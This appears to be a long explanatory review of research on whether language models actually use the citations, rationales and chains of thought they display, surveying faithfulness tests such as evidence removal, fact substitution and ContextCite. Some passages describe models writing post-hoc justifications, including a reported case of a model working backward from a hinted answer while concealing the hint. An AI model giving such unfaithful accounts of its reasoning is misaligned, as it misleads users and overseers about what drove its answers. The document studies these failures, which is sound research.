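# Do Language Models Use the Evidence They Highlight? Tests of Citations, Rationales and Chains of Thought

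## What would it mean for a model to use the evidence it highlights?

Many systems built on language models show evidence beside their answers. A search assistant may attach a numbered citation to each sentence, and a moderation tool may quote words from a comment to explain the comment's removal. Sometimes the model used this evidence to reach its answer, and sometimes it reached the answer another way and the evidence merely fits. Readers naturally assume the model used the evidence, but nothing in the text shows whether it did. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what produced the answer.

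### What a model draws on

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the preceding text, including the instructions, any documents in the prompt, the question and its own output so far. The model therefore always conditions on its context, but which parts of that context affect the answer, and how, remains an open question.

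A model can also answer from parametric memory, the facts it absorbed into its weights during training, without being given a document. For example, it will probably continue the prompt "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest". Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied context when it conflicts with this memory. The balance between the two is unstable. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts that assert, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital of Poland. In one of the models, Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points.

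Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplements what a model learned in training with retrieved text. A search step finds passages that match the question, and the system adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), an early paper on the method, says one advantage of such hybrid systems is that people can inspect and revise the knowledge a model accesses. That advantage depends on the model actually using the passages.

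A citation is a marker in the answer that points to one of the retrieved passages. In an example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), a model names Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites the first of five retrieved passages, an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan call the marker "a promise about provenance".

A rationale is the part of the input that a person or a model marks as support for an answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of texts in which people have marked rationales, such as the phrases in a film review that justify the label "negative".

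A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm may first work out that the third side is 13 cm, then add the three lengths to get 30 cm. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which made the technique popular, described such chains as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but noted that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question.

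These forms of evidence differ in how much they let a reader check. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) compares them using an invented case in which a moderation system wrongly removes a comment that uses a swear word to praise a barbecue restaurant. The false claim that the comment contains a personal attack appears in both a free-text explanation and a chain of thought, and a reader who sees only those can't tell that it is false. A reader who sees the quoted sentence can tell that the comment attacks nobody. A quotation can therefore help readers catch errors whether or not it influenced the decision. Elbakian and Carton separate this use ("external faithfulness") from the question of what drove the prediction ("internal faithfulness"). They call explanations that a model writes on request intrinsically unfaithful in the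 internal sense, because the model generates them alongside the label. This seems too strong. An explanation generated this way isn't guaranteed to be faithful, but the same passage may still have influenced both the explanation and the label.

### Three routes from evidence to answer

Suppose a prompt contains a passage, and the model gives an answer and a rationale that points to the passage. At least three causal explanations fit this output.

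In direct use, the passage shapes the answer through the model's internal computation. The rationale accurately describes this, although deleting it would not change the answer. In mediation, the passage shapes the written rationale, and the rationale shapes the answer. The model writes down an intermediate result and works from it. In post-rationalization, the model first gets the answer from parametric memory or a hint in the prompt, then fits the rationale to it.

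"First" here refers to the order of computation, which can differ from the order of the text. Barez and colleagues describe a case where experimenters gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activations indicated that it had worked backwards from the hinted answer, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

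The order of writing does settle one thing. A token can depend only on what stands to its left, so a rationale that follows the answer cannot have caused it, which rules out mediation. When the rationale comes first, all three stories remain possible, and a formula in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) makes the reason visible. With Q for the question and everything else in the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer, it amounts to:

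P(C, A | Q) = P(C | Q) × P(A | Q, C)

The last factor, P(A | Q, C), also depends on Q because the model still has the question and the passages in its context when it writes the answer. It may take the answer from them, from its weights or from the chain. If P(A | Q, C) stays the same whatever chain replaces C, the answer does not depend on the chain. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) calls such reasoning "decorative" and contrasts it with chains that form part of the computation.

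Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, use two tests to classify what a model's answer depends on. In one, they replace the chain of thought with random reasoning, and in the other, they add a remark favouring a wrong answer to the instructions. If the answer changes only in the first test, they call the structure a "causal chain", which they consider ideal. If it changes only in the second, they call it a "common cause", which they interpret as the model explaining a belief it already held. The structure is "full connection" if the answer changes in both tests, and "isolation" if it changes in neither and the model behaves as if it had memorised the answer. They expect real models to mix reasoning with explaining.

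This scheme is somewhat coarse for questions about evidence. A model that takes its answer straight from a passage and reports the passage truthfully would count as a common cause, as would a model that follows a hint and invents a derivation, because the written chain has no effect on the answer in either case. To tell them apart, one has to know whether the passage affected the answer.

### The capital of Germany

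*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the text doesn't reveal whether the model used the document it cites. Someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the prompt contains two documents. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have had the answer in memory and then found a document that agreed.

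A slightly longer output also allows for mediation. A model might write, "Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, so the answer is Berlin." It could produce this same sentence in all three cases. Under direct use, the document determined the answer, and the first half of the sentence records that. Under mediation, the model copied the final "Berlin" from the one it had just written. Under post-rationalization, the answer came from the model's weights, and the clause about document 1 only justifies it, even though it comes first.

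The ambiguity is worst for well-known facts. Fouilhé and colleagues also tested their models without any conflicting statement, and those with 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of the world's capitals. When asked who wrote particular books, Pythia models (a family of open research models) of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled no authors. If one of these small models names an author whom the passage also names, memory is an unlikely source, but it is a likely source of the answer "Berlin" for almost any model.

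More examples of the same kind of output would not help, because causal models with different structures can yield the same observations and still respond differently to interventions (*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, 2024). Two edits would be enough in the Berlin case, provided the model follows a single route.

| Route | Document 1 now says Bonn; the written clause still says Berlin | The written clause now says Bonn; document 1 still says Berlin |
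|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Bonn | Berlin |
| Mediation | Berlin | Bonn |
| Post-rationalization from memory | Berlin | Berlin |

Real models will rarely be this simple. A model's memory and the document may each be enough to produce "Berlin", so removing either one changes nothing. An edit can also alter the process it is meant to reveal. A model might rely on document 1 when it contains "Berlin" but fall back on memory when the edited document contains something absurd. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. They expect a faithful model to change either its statement or the way it arrives at the statement when the relevant information in a cited document changes. An unchanged answer after an edit is therefore evidence of post-rationalization, and fairly good evidence if the edit is believable, but it does not prove that the model made no use of the original passage.

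### Correct, plausible and faithful

A citation is correct when the cited passage supports the statement. Checking this requires the passage and the statement and no knowledge of the model; researchers often leave the job to a classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another. Correctness of the citation is also separate from the truth of the answer, since a model can accurately cite a document that is wrong. (Some papers use the term "answer faithfulness" for what is really correctness, which has caused a good deal of confusion.)

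Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers had been conflating plausibility with faithfulness, and that human judgement can measure only plausibility. They reason that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also reject comparison with human-marked rationales as a test of faithfulness, because the marks show what a person thinks the model should have relied on.

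Showing that people make better decisions with explanations doesn't establish that the model used the highlighted evidence, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust outputs with the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the system reached any output. DeYoung and colleagues make a similar distinction in their benchmark. They treat agreement with human rationales as a measure of plausibility, and separately measure how the prediction changes when the rationale is removed (comprehensiveness) or is the only text left (sufficiency).

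Jacovi and Goldberg also ask the field to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates a much larger computation and loses information, so the two will diverge on some inputs. A determined critic can always find a counterexample, and a verdict of "unfaithful" that applies to every method doesn't help anyone choose between them. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

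For citations, Wallat and colleagues offer a definition with three conditions. A citation of a passage is faithful if:

- the passage was among the documents in the model's context;
- the passage supports the claim behind the statement;
- the passage had a causal effect on the claim.

They refer to the claim behind the statement because models often attach citations to fragments. In an answer about penguins, for example, the citation may follow the single word "tallest", while the claim that needs support is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

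The second condition is correctness, so a faithful citation under this definition is always correct. This is stricter than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. If a model misreads a passage, draws a false conclusion and cites the passage, the citation accurately identifies the cause of the error but still fails, because the passage does not support the claim. The Berlin example leaves the third condition open, and earlier evaluations had mostly neglected it. Wallat and colleagues test it indirectly, by planting words from an answer in other documents. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, an earlier version of the paper, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) suggest that a model whose answer came from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out.

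Barez and colleagues set out a longer list of conditions for chains of thought. The steps should be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would affect the conclusion, and the conclusion should depend on the reasoning given. The chain should also be complete, disclosing every critical cause though not necessarily every internal computation, and sound, following correct standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues call these four properties jointly necessary, but they also concede that a model can itself reason badly, in which case an accurate record of its reasoning would be unsound. The causal conditions and completeness matter most for judging whether evidence shaped an answer.

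### Shallow chains of thought

In many chains of thought that accompany answers about documents, the model copies or restates evidence from the source and then answers, with little or no inference in between. We call these "shallow chains of thought." The literature has no settled term for them, and our working definition has no sharp boundary.

A chain that restates evidence is shallow if it draws no consequences from that evidence. *REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to restate facts from the source within the chain, as an alternative to attaching citations after the answer. A larger model writes the training examples and is instructed not to end a sentence on the quoted evidence. It has to continue with a phrase such as "which tells me" and draw a consequence. A separate verifier model must also be able to recover the answer from the restated facts alone. This requirement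 is closer to a test of correctness than of faithfulness, because it establishes that the facts are enough for the verifier, while the model that wrote the chain may have got the answer from elsewhere.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, so a shallow chain can still be faithful. If a model copies "the capital of Germany is Berlin" from document 1 and takes its answer from the copy, there was no further inference to report. A detailed chain can also be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe how a model might solve the triangle problem after someone has added the false hint that 5, 12 and 13 make 32. It could go through every step of the geometry and then copy 32 at the end without mentioning the hint, which would conceal what decided the answer.

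The faithfulness of a shallow chain is more doubtful when the question is harder. For example, a model asked whether Berlin has more inhabitants than Paris might copy the two population figures from its documents and then answer "yes" or "no" without writing out how it compared them. If both figures influenced the answer, the chain has identified the right evidence but omitted a step, and whether it counts as faithful depends on how critical one considers that step.

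Shallow chains are also hard to test because the copied sentence and the passage carry the same information, so a model that loses one can still use the other. If an experimenter deletes only one of them and the answer doesn't change, they cannot conclude that the model had ignored the deleted text.

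## How can we test whether a passage shaped an answer?

The two edits to the Berlin example follow a general method, which is to change the input, ask again, and check whether the answer changes or the model becomes less confident in it. Tests of this kind differ in what they edit, how often they run the model and how much of its output they need. They are fairly easy to run, but it can be hard to tell why an answer changed or didn't.

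### Removing the rationale, or everything else

DeYoung and colleagues built two scores on this idea for their benchmark. Both start from the answer the model gave on the full input and follow the probability of that same answer when part of the input is missing:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(rationale alone)

Suppose a model labels a film review "positive" with a probability of 0.90 and highlights one sentence as its rationale. The probability falls to 0.35 when that sentence is removed, and to 0.84 when only that sentence is kept. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so removing the sentence eliminated most of the model's confidence. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, so the sentence alone supports almost as much confidence as the whole review. Confusingly, a *low* sufficiency score means the rationale is sufficient.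 Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) write in *UNIREX* that higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency both indicate greater faithfulness.

A sentence can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If the probability had stayed at 0.88 without the sentence, the sentence would be enough for the answer but not necessary, perhaps because the reviewer makes the same point twice. If the probability had been 0.35 without the sentence and 0.40 with the sentence alone, the model would have needed both the sentence and other parts of the review. Either score can also be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the sentence makes the model more confident in its answer, and sufficiency is negative when the rest of the text had lowered that confidence.

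Neither score has a natural threshold, so DeYoung and colleagues also computed both for randomly chosen words. They averaged each score over rationales of several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. On film reviews, words chosen by LIME, a method that estimates importance from altered copies of the input, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random words. But on a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, random words had a sufficiency of 0.005, which is better than the 0.022 for words chosen by the model's attention weights. The model was bad at this task and its confidence barely depended on which words it saw, so even random words got a score that would have looked excellent without a baseline.

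Each score takes one extra run of the model and requires the probability the model assigns to the answer. Some commercial models return only text, so the experimenter has to estimate that probability by running each input repeatedly and counting how often the answer appears. Ten runs of each input would usually be enough to distinguish a probability of 0.90 from one of 0.35, but distinguishing 0.90 from 0.84 would take about 250.

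### Replacing a fact with a false one

We can test whether an answer depended on something in a passage by removing the passage, or replace a fact in it to test whether that specific information in the answer came from the passage.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They start with questions that the model answers correctly from a passage, where the answer is a named entity such as a person, place or date. Software then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity, and the model answers again. In their example, the question is whom the US fought in the First World War, and the passage says that the US declared war on Germany in April 1917. The edited passage replaces Germany with Taiwan. The model has followed the passage if it now answers "Taiwan" and has relied on what it learned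 in training if it still answers "Germany".

They summarise the results in a memorization ratio, where p_o is the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer and p_s the share on which it switches to the substitute:

memorization ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

If a model keeps its answer on 20 questions out of 100, switches to the false fact on 50 and says something else on 30, the ratio is 20/70, or about 0.29. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, although the edit affected them too, so it is better to report all three shares. The test needs only the text of the answer and one extra run per false fact, so it works on closed models.

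A switch to "Taiwan" is strong evidence that the model read the edited passage, because it would be unlikely to have named Taiwan otherwise, but it is weaker evidence that the original passage shaped the original answer. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) argues that such tests confuse where an answer came from with how the model resolves a conflict. The original passage agreed with the model's memory, and the edited one contradicts it. A model might answer "Germany" from memory in the original run and follow the passage only when the two disagree. An absurd edit can also make a model fall back on its memory, as in the Berlin example.

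### Removing passages one at a time, or many at random

Unlike comprehensiveness, leave-one-out removal doesn't require a rationale to test. The experimenter removes one passage at a time, putting it back before removing the next, and records how far the probability of the original answer falls each time. The passage whose removal causes the largest fall had the most influence, given that all the others were present.

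Removing passages one at a time takes one run per passage, or one per sentence for a finer result, which requires a lot of computation with large models and long prompts. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates the results more than 300 times faster by reusing stored computations, working down from larger blocks of text to smaller ones, and using a small model in place of the large one. Using the small model assumes that both models depend on the same passages.

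ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, removes many sentences at once. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make a copy of the context in which each sentence has a 50% chance of being left out.
3. Compute the probability that the model would give its original response, word for word, with this copy as its context.
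4. Repeat with new random copies, 32 times in the standard set-up.
5. Fit a simple model that predicts the results from which sentences were present.

The simple model is a weighted sum:

log-odds of the original response ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was missing, and so on for all d sentences. The weight w₁ estimates how much the first sentence contributed. The method uses log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probability p because a sum can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most weights to zero on the assumption that only a few sentences matter for any one statement, so the method can work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 runs were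 enough to trace the answer to two of them. The effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of their separate effects, as the weighted sum requires.

The scores can pick out several facts that a model combined. Llama-3-70B named Steven Wilson when asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The three highest-scoring sentences give the album's date (7.96), list King Crimson among Wilson's collaborators (5.17) and name the album as his (4.88).

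Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out removal, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every other method at finding sentences whose removal made the original response less likely. In a more independent check, the context contained hidden malicious instructions, so the experimenters knew what had caused the response. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

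ContextCite can miss a passage's influence when that influence comes through text the model has already written. If a response says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite tests the second sentence with the first still in place. The model can work out the age from the birth year, so removing the source passage may have no effect. Similarly, the method can miss evidence that influenced an answer through the chain of thought.

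| Test | Extra runs per answer | What the experimenter must see |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 1 for each score | Probability of the answer |
| Replacing a fact | 1 for each false fact | Text of the answer |
| Leave-one-out removal | 1 for each passage or sentence | Probability of the answer |
| ContextCite | About 32 | Probability of the response |

All of these require control over the prompt. Someone using a search assistant that retrieves its own passages usually can't run any of them.

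Two more recent methods need less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns once, from many examples, how a model's attention patterns predict the effects of removals. Analysing a new answer then takes little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals. *MaxShapley* (2025) needs neither internals nor probabilities. It scores how well each source supports each key point of the answer, then calculates each source's share of the credit without removing anything. That may be a fair way to pay publishers, but a source can support an answer without the model having used it.

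### When removal changes nothing

Suppose two retrieved passages state the same fact, and a model gives the answer a probability of 0.90 if it sees at least one of them and 0.30 if it sees neither. Leave-one-out removal scores each passage by how much the probability drops when only that passage is removed. Removing either one leaves the probability at 0.90, so both passages score zero, even though together they raised the probability by 0.60.

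Shapley values, which come from game theory, instead credit each passage with the average increase it brings when the passages are added to an empty prompt in every possible order. In this example, whichever passage comes first adds 0.60 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.30. The calculation needs a result for every subset of passages (1,024 subsets for ten passages), so *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls it feasible only for small numbers of documents. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out a reasonable choice when computing power is limited, but less accurate and robust than Shapley values. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with leave-one-out in teams of AI agents, where scores collapse when each agent has a clone that can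 cover for it.

ContextCite can still detect an effect when two passages state the same fact. Its random removals take out both passages in about a quarter of the runs, so each gets some weight, about 0.30 if one fits probabilities directly. With five copies, all of them disappear in only one run in 32, and each weight shrinks to about 0.04. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their weighted sum to fail when many sentences carry the same information. They suggest leaving a few runs out of the fit and checking whether the weights predict the results of those runs.

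Editing every copy at once is simpler. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) replaces the answer in all the retrieved passages with another entity of the same kind, so that no passage still gives the original. This works if the software finds every copy. A search for "Germany" would miss a passage that mentions only "the Kaiser's army".

A fact stored in the model's weights is harder to delete than one in the passage, so researchers usually ask the question without the passage first and then test only the facts the model doesn't know. Brink and colleagues asked in three different ways and treated a fact as known if any of the three produced the right answer. The models they tested, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, recalled roughly half of the entities sampled from Wikipedia. This screening makes a positive result much more convincing, but it limits the test to facts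 the model can hardly answer without the passage. It doesn't show whether an answer the model already knew, such as "Berlin", came from the passage or from memory.

For facts that a model knows, Brink and colleagues offer a test that requires no edits. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations whether an answer came from the passage or from memory, using examples in which only one source was available. On new examples it scored up to 0.96 out of 1. When either source would have been enough, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. If the classifier is right, removing the passage would wrongly suggest that the model had ignored it, because the model could still give many of the same answers from memory. The classifier may rely partly on wording, though, since its accuracy fell to 0.724 on paragraphs that contained the answer in an unrelated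 context.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

When the key words are cut out of a review, a model's confidence may fall because it has lost information or, if it has never seen texts with such gaps, because the gaps themselves affect it. A fall in confidence could come from either.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why this undermines the scores. Imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To test it, an experimenter replaces each word with a blank token that never appeared in the training data. Every score now depends on what the classifier predicts for the blank. Since the classifier learned nothing about blanks, that prediction comes largely from its starting weights and other arbitrary choices in training. Two models that had learned the same things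 about words could therefore get different scores.

Their remedy is to train the model on damaged texts too. Each batch includes a second copy of every example, with the same label but most of the words missing. This made models up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on incomplete inputs and lowered accuracy on normal ones by only 0.7 points. It also changed the faithfulness scores. On the yes/no questions, the comprehensiveness of the best rationales a search could find fell from 72.8 points with normal training to 47.8 with the damaged texts included. Part of the higher score was probably due to the strangeness of the edited texts.

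Retraining is practical for small classifiers, but few experimenters can retrain a commercial language model, and the retrained model would differ from the one people use. For tests without retraining, Hase and colleagues recommend hiding words from the model's attention or replacing them with a blank token it knows from training, which disturbed their models less than deleting words did. Removing whole sentences also helps, although it can still change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

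Replacing a fact with a false one leaves the passage intact if the substitute fits. Longpre and colleagues asked people whether the substitutes were grammatical in context. People accepted 84% of random substitutes of the same type as the original. They accepted 98% of those chosen by both type and popularity, which matched the rate for unedited passages. When the substitute was of a different type, as in a passage where the United Nations guards the gates of heaven, they accepted only 16%. However, being grammatical is a weak requirement, which even the sentence about Taiwan meets.

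Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that testing by edits suits large language models at all. These models may refuse to answer an odd input or change their answer because a comma is missing, and the same input can produce different answers on different runs. They may also keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment has been removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that this can show that an explanation was unfaithful, because the highlighted words can't have been the basis of the prediction. That follows only if the model couldn't have switched to relying on the remaining text or its memory. Their other objections seem to me to call for repeated runs and better controls, but not to rule out testing by edits. Another method, simulatability gain, measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour.

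### What sufficiency tracks

Sufficiency tests are especially prone to these problems because they often reduce a text to a few disconnected words. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (November 2025) examined whether the sufficiency score at least measures how informative a rationale is. They fine-tuned four small models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with 110 to 160 million parameters) on tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection, and scored rationales that people had marked.

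Models generally made more correct predictions on the 10% of examples with the highest scores than on the 10% with the lowest, the opposite of what we would expect if a low score meant an informative rationale. On the task where training models to attend to the rationales helped most, the gap among models trained this way was 62 percentage points for BERT and 75 for GPT-Neo, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. The score also did not predict how easily a model could learn to pick out the rationale words.

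Some of this may come from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label in their illustration. If a model gives that label a probability of only 0.20 on the full text, the score can't be higher than 0.20, so wrong predictions will tend to have low scores whatever the rationale.

Kamp and colleagues propose renaming the score "contextual impact", because it measures what the rest of the text adds to or takes away from the rationale. A score of zero means that the rest makes no net difference. The score can be zero even when the rationale is weak, since it is zero whether both probabilities are 0.90 or both are 0.40. Both probabilities are therefore worth reporting along with their difference. In the film review example, the probability of 0.84 for the sentence alone is more informative than the score of 0.06, and would be more informative still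 next to the probability for a random sentence of the same length.

### Separating the evidence from the edit

Even a natural-looking edit makes a prompt longer or shorter, moves other passages and changes words, and models can react to any of these changes. A matched control is a second edit of the same size and kind that leaves the relevant evidence alone. The effect of the evidence is the difference between the two edits' effects on the answer.

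*What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) uses sham edits, matched for length and position, on questions that a model had answered wrongly. Compared with the sham edits, adding a supporting passage had an effect of 0.223 (95% confidence interval 0.181 to 0.267), and deleting passages that didn't support the answer had an effect of 0.101 (0.077 to 0.126). Both effects depended on what the passages said, not just on the length of the prompt. The same logic applies to citation measures such as the cite gap, which is based on hiding the passages that a model cites.

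When a test plants a false fact in a passage, the unedited passage serves as a control, because it shows how often the model would have given the false answer anyway. *RAG-Stress* (2026) reports that this almost never happened. With the edited evidence, a Llama model switched from the correct answer to the planted one in 55.4% of 2,028 pairs, and a Qwen model did so in 56.1% of 1,554. Longpre and colleagues control for the effect of editing the passage by replacing the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This leaves the fact unchanged, so a model that switches to an unrelated answer is reacting to the edit.

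Without a control, a test can appear to show a large effect where there is none. Khan and Bhuyan used a planting probe, which adds words from an answer to another passage to see whether the model will cite that passage. In one version, they measured citation rates of 79% to 90%. The rate was 100% without any planted words, because this version selected passages that the model was already citing elsewhere.

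Comparing versions of a text with different numbers of edits can reverse the direction of a result. *ChainCheck* (2026) examines systems that judge whether a set of passages is sufficient to answer a question. For one system, a measure of its response to the chain of evidence linking the passages was −0.205 when the versions had different numbers of edits and +0.180 when the numbers matched. The test used only 122 heavily overlapping records, and its formal verdict was inconclusive. Matching the numbers also meant editing a second passage, which may have made that passage less coherent and so affected the result.

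## Do answers follow the evidence a model is given?

Answers usually depend on the evidence in the prompt, but how much they depend on it varies with the task, the instructions and what the model learned in training. Some of the most direct tests use documents in which people have marked the evidence. Experimenters can then point out that evidence to the model, show it alone or remove it, without relying on the model to report what it used.

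### Removing evidence that people have marked

Elbakian and Carton ran this kind of test on GPT-4 (2023) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), using 300 examples from each of five datasets. In SciFact, the model reads the abstract of a scientific paper and decides whether it supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. HealthFC is a similar task with health claims and clinical documents. In Evidence Inference, the model decides how two treatments compared in a study. In MultiRC, it decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a short text is correct, and in WikiAttack, whether a comment from a Wikipedia discussion contains a personal attack.

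They prompted each model in seven ways. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions and the document, and a few-shot prompt adds some solved examples. Two others add an instruction to quote the evidence, either before or after the answer. The remaining three use evidence that people marked. One points it out alongside the document, one shows it without the document, and one removes it from the document. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with the few-shot prompt and with these last three.

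| Dataset | Few-shot | Evidence pointed out | Evidence alone | Evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 84.3% | 94.7% | 90.7% | 63.3% |
| HealthFC | 73.3% | 94.7% | 85.0% | 67.7% |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 72.1% |
| WikiAttack | 77.7% | 81.3% | 91.7% | 53.3% |
| MultiRC | 89.3% | 88.7% | 82.7% | 66.3% |

Removing the evidence made both GPT-4 and Gemini less accurate on every dataset. On SciFact, GPT-4 did better with the evidence alone than with the whole abstract. For example, one claim was that gene expression barely varies among genetically identical cells, but a sentence in the abstract stated that such cells "can display markedly different phenotypes". When GPT-4 had the whole abstract, it overlooked this sentence and answered that the document contained no relevant information. It correctly answered that the evidence contradicted the claim when it was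 given only that sentence.

Accuracy is only a rough measure of whether answers follow the evidence. If an abstract loses its one relevant sentence, "no information" becomes the right answer, but it is marked wrong because the scoring still uses the original label. Some of the lost accuracy comes from answers that changed correctly after the edit. None of the seven conditions removes a similar amount of other text, so removing any text may also have lowered accuracy, though this probably doesn't account for a fall of 21 points.

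Quoting evidence before rather than after answering made little difference. Gemini showed no significant difference on any dataset. GPT-4 was 4 to 5 points more accurate on SciFact, MultiRC and HealthFC when it answered first, whereas we would expect it to be less accurate if quoting helped it use the evidence. *RecaLLM* (2026) suggests a possible reason. In its tests, models were worse at looking up a value in a long prompt after reasoning than when asked for it directly, perhaps because the text they had just written interfered.

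When the models quoted first, they often left out evidence that people had marked. Elbakian and Carton compared the models' performance on these examples when the marked evidence was missing and when the prompt pointed it out. Across the five datasets, GPT-4 gave the right label both times in 223 of 369 cases. They conclude that the document usually contained other evidence that was just as good, so the model hadn't really missed anything. This is plausible, and such redundancy also makes evidence hard to detect by removing one passage at a time. But GPT-4 may have already known some of the answers, especially on health questions, and a guess has an even chance of being right when there are two labels.

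Elbakian and Carton were mainly interested in external faithfulness, meaning whether the quotations help a reader catch wrong labels. On some datasets, poor quotations did seem to indicate a wrong label. They scored the overlap between GPT-4's quotations and the text marked by humans from 0 to 1. On SciFact, the overlap averaged 0.76 when the label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. On HealthFC, the difference was small (0.37 and 0.29) and not significant. Even a strong relationship would not establish internal faithfulness, meaning whether the quotations reflect what drove the label, because post-rationalization could produce the same pattern.

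### When the marks give away the label

In WikiAttack, people marked evidence only in comments they had labelled as attacks. A model could therefore work out the label from whether the prompt contained any evidence, without reading that evidence. This may be why GPT-4 did 10 points better with the evidence alone than with the evidence and the full comment.

The same problem exaggerates the relationship between bad quotations and wrong labels. If GPT-4 mistakes a harmless comment for an attack and quotes a few words from it, the quotation automatically gets an overlap of zero, because people marked nothing in that comment. On the WikiAttack comments that GPT-4 labelled wrongly, it found 92% of the marked evidence on average, but people had marked only 18% of what it quoted. We would expect roughly these figures if many of the comments had no marks. SciFact shows a similar pattern (75% and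 12%), probably because abstracts with no bearing on a claim have no marked sentences either.

MultiRC gives clearer results than WikiAttack because the presence of marks doesn't reveal the label. Its marks show which sentences are relevant to the question, and the proposed answer can be true or false. Pointing out the evidence in MultiRC made almost no difference, while removing it lowered GPT-4's score by 23 points. The model apparently found the evidence without help, and its answers depended on it. To get equally clear results from WikiAttack, one could count only the comments that contain marked evidence, or mark random words in harmless comments as a matched control.

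### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues ran their substitution test, which replaces the answer in a passage with a false one. They tested T5, a language model they had trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. The version trained on questions from web searches rarely gave the false answer more than half the time, and kept its original answer in up to 20% of cases. The version trained on questions about news articles kept its original answer in up to 75% of cases. Larger models kept their original answers more often.

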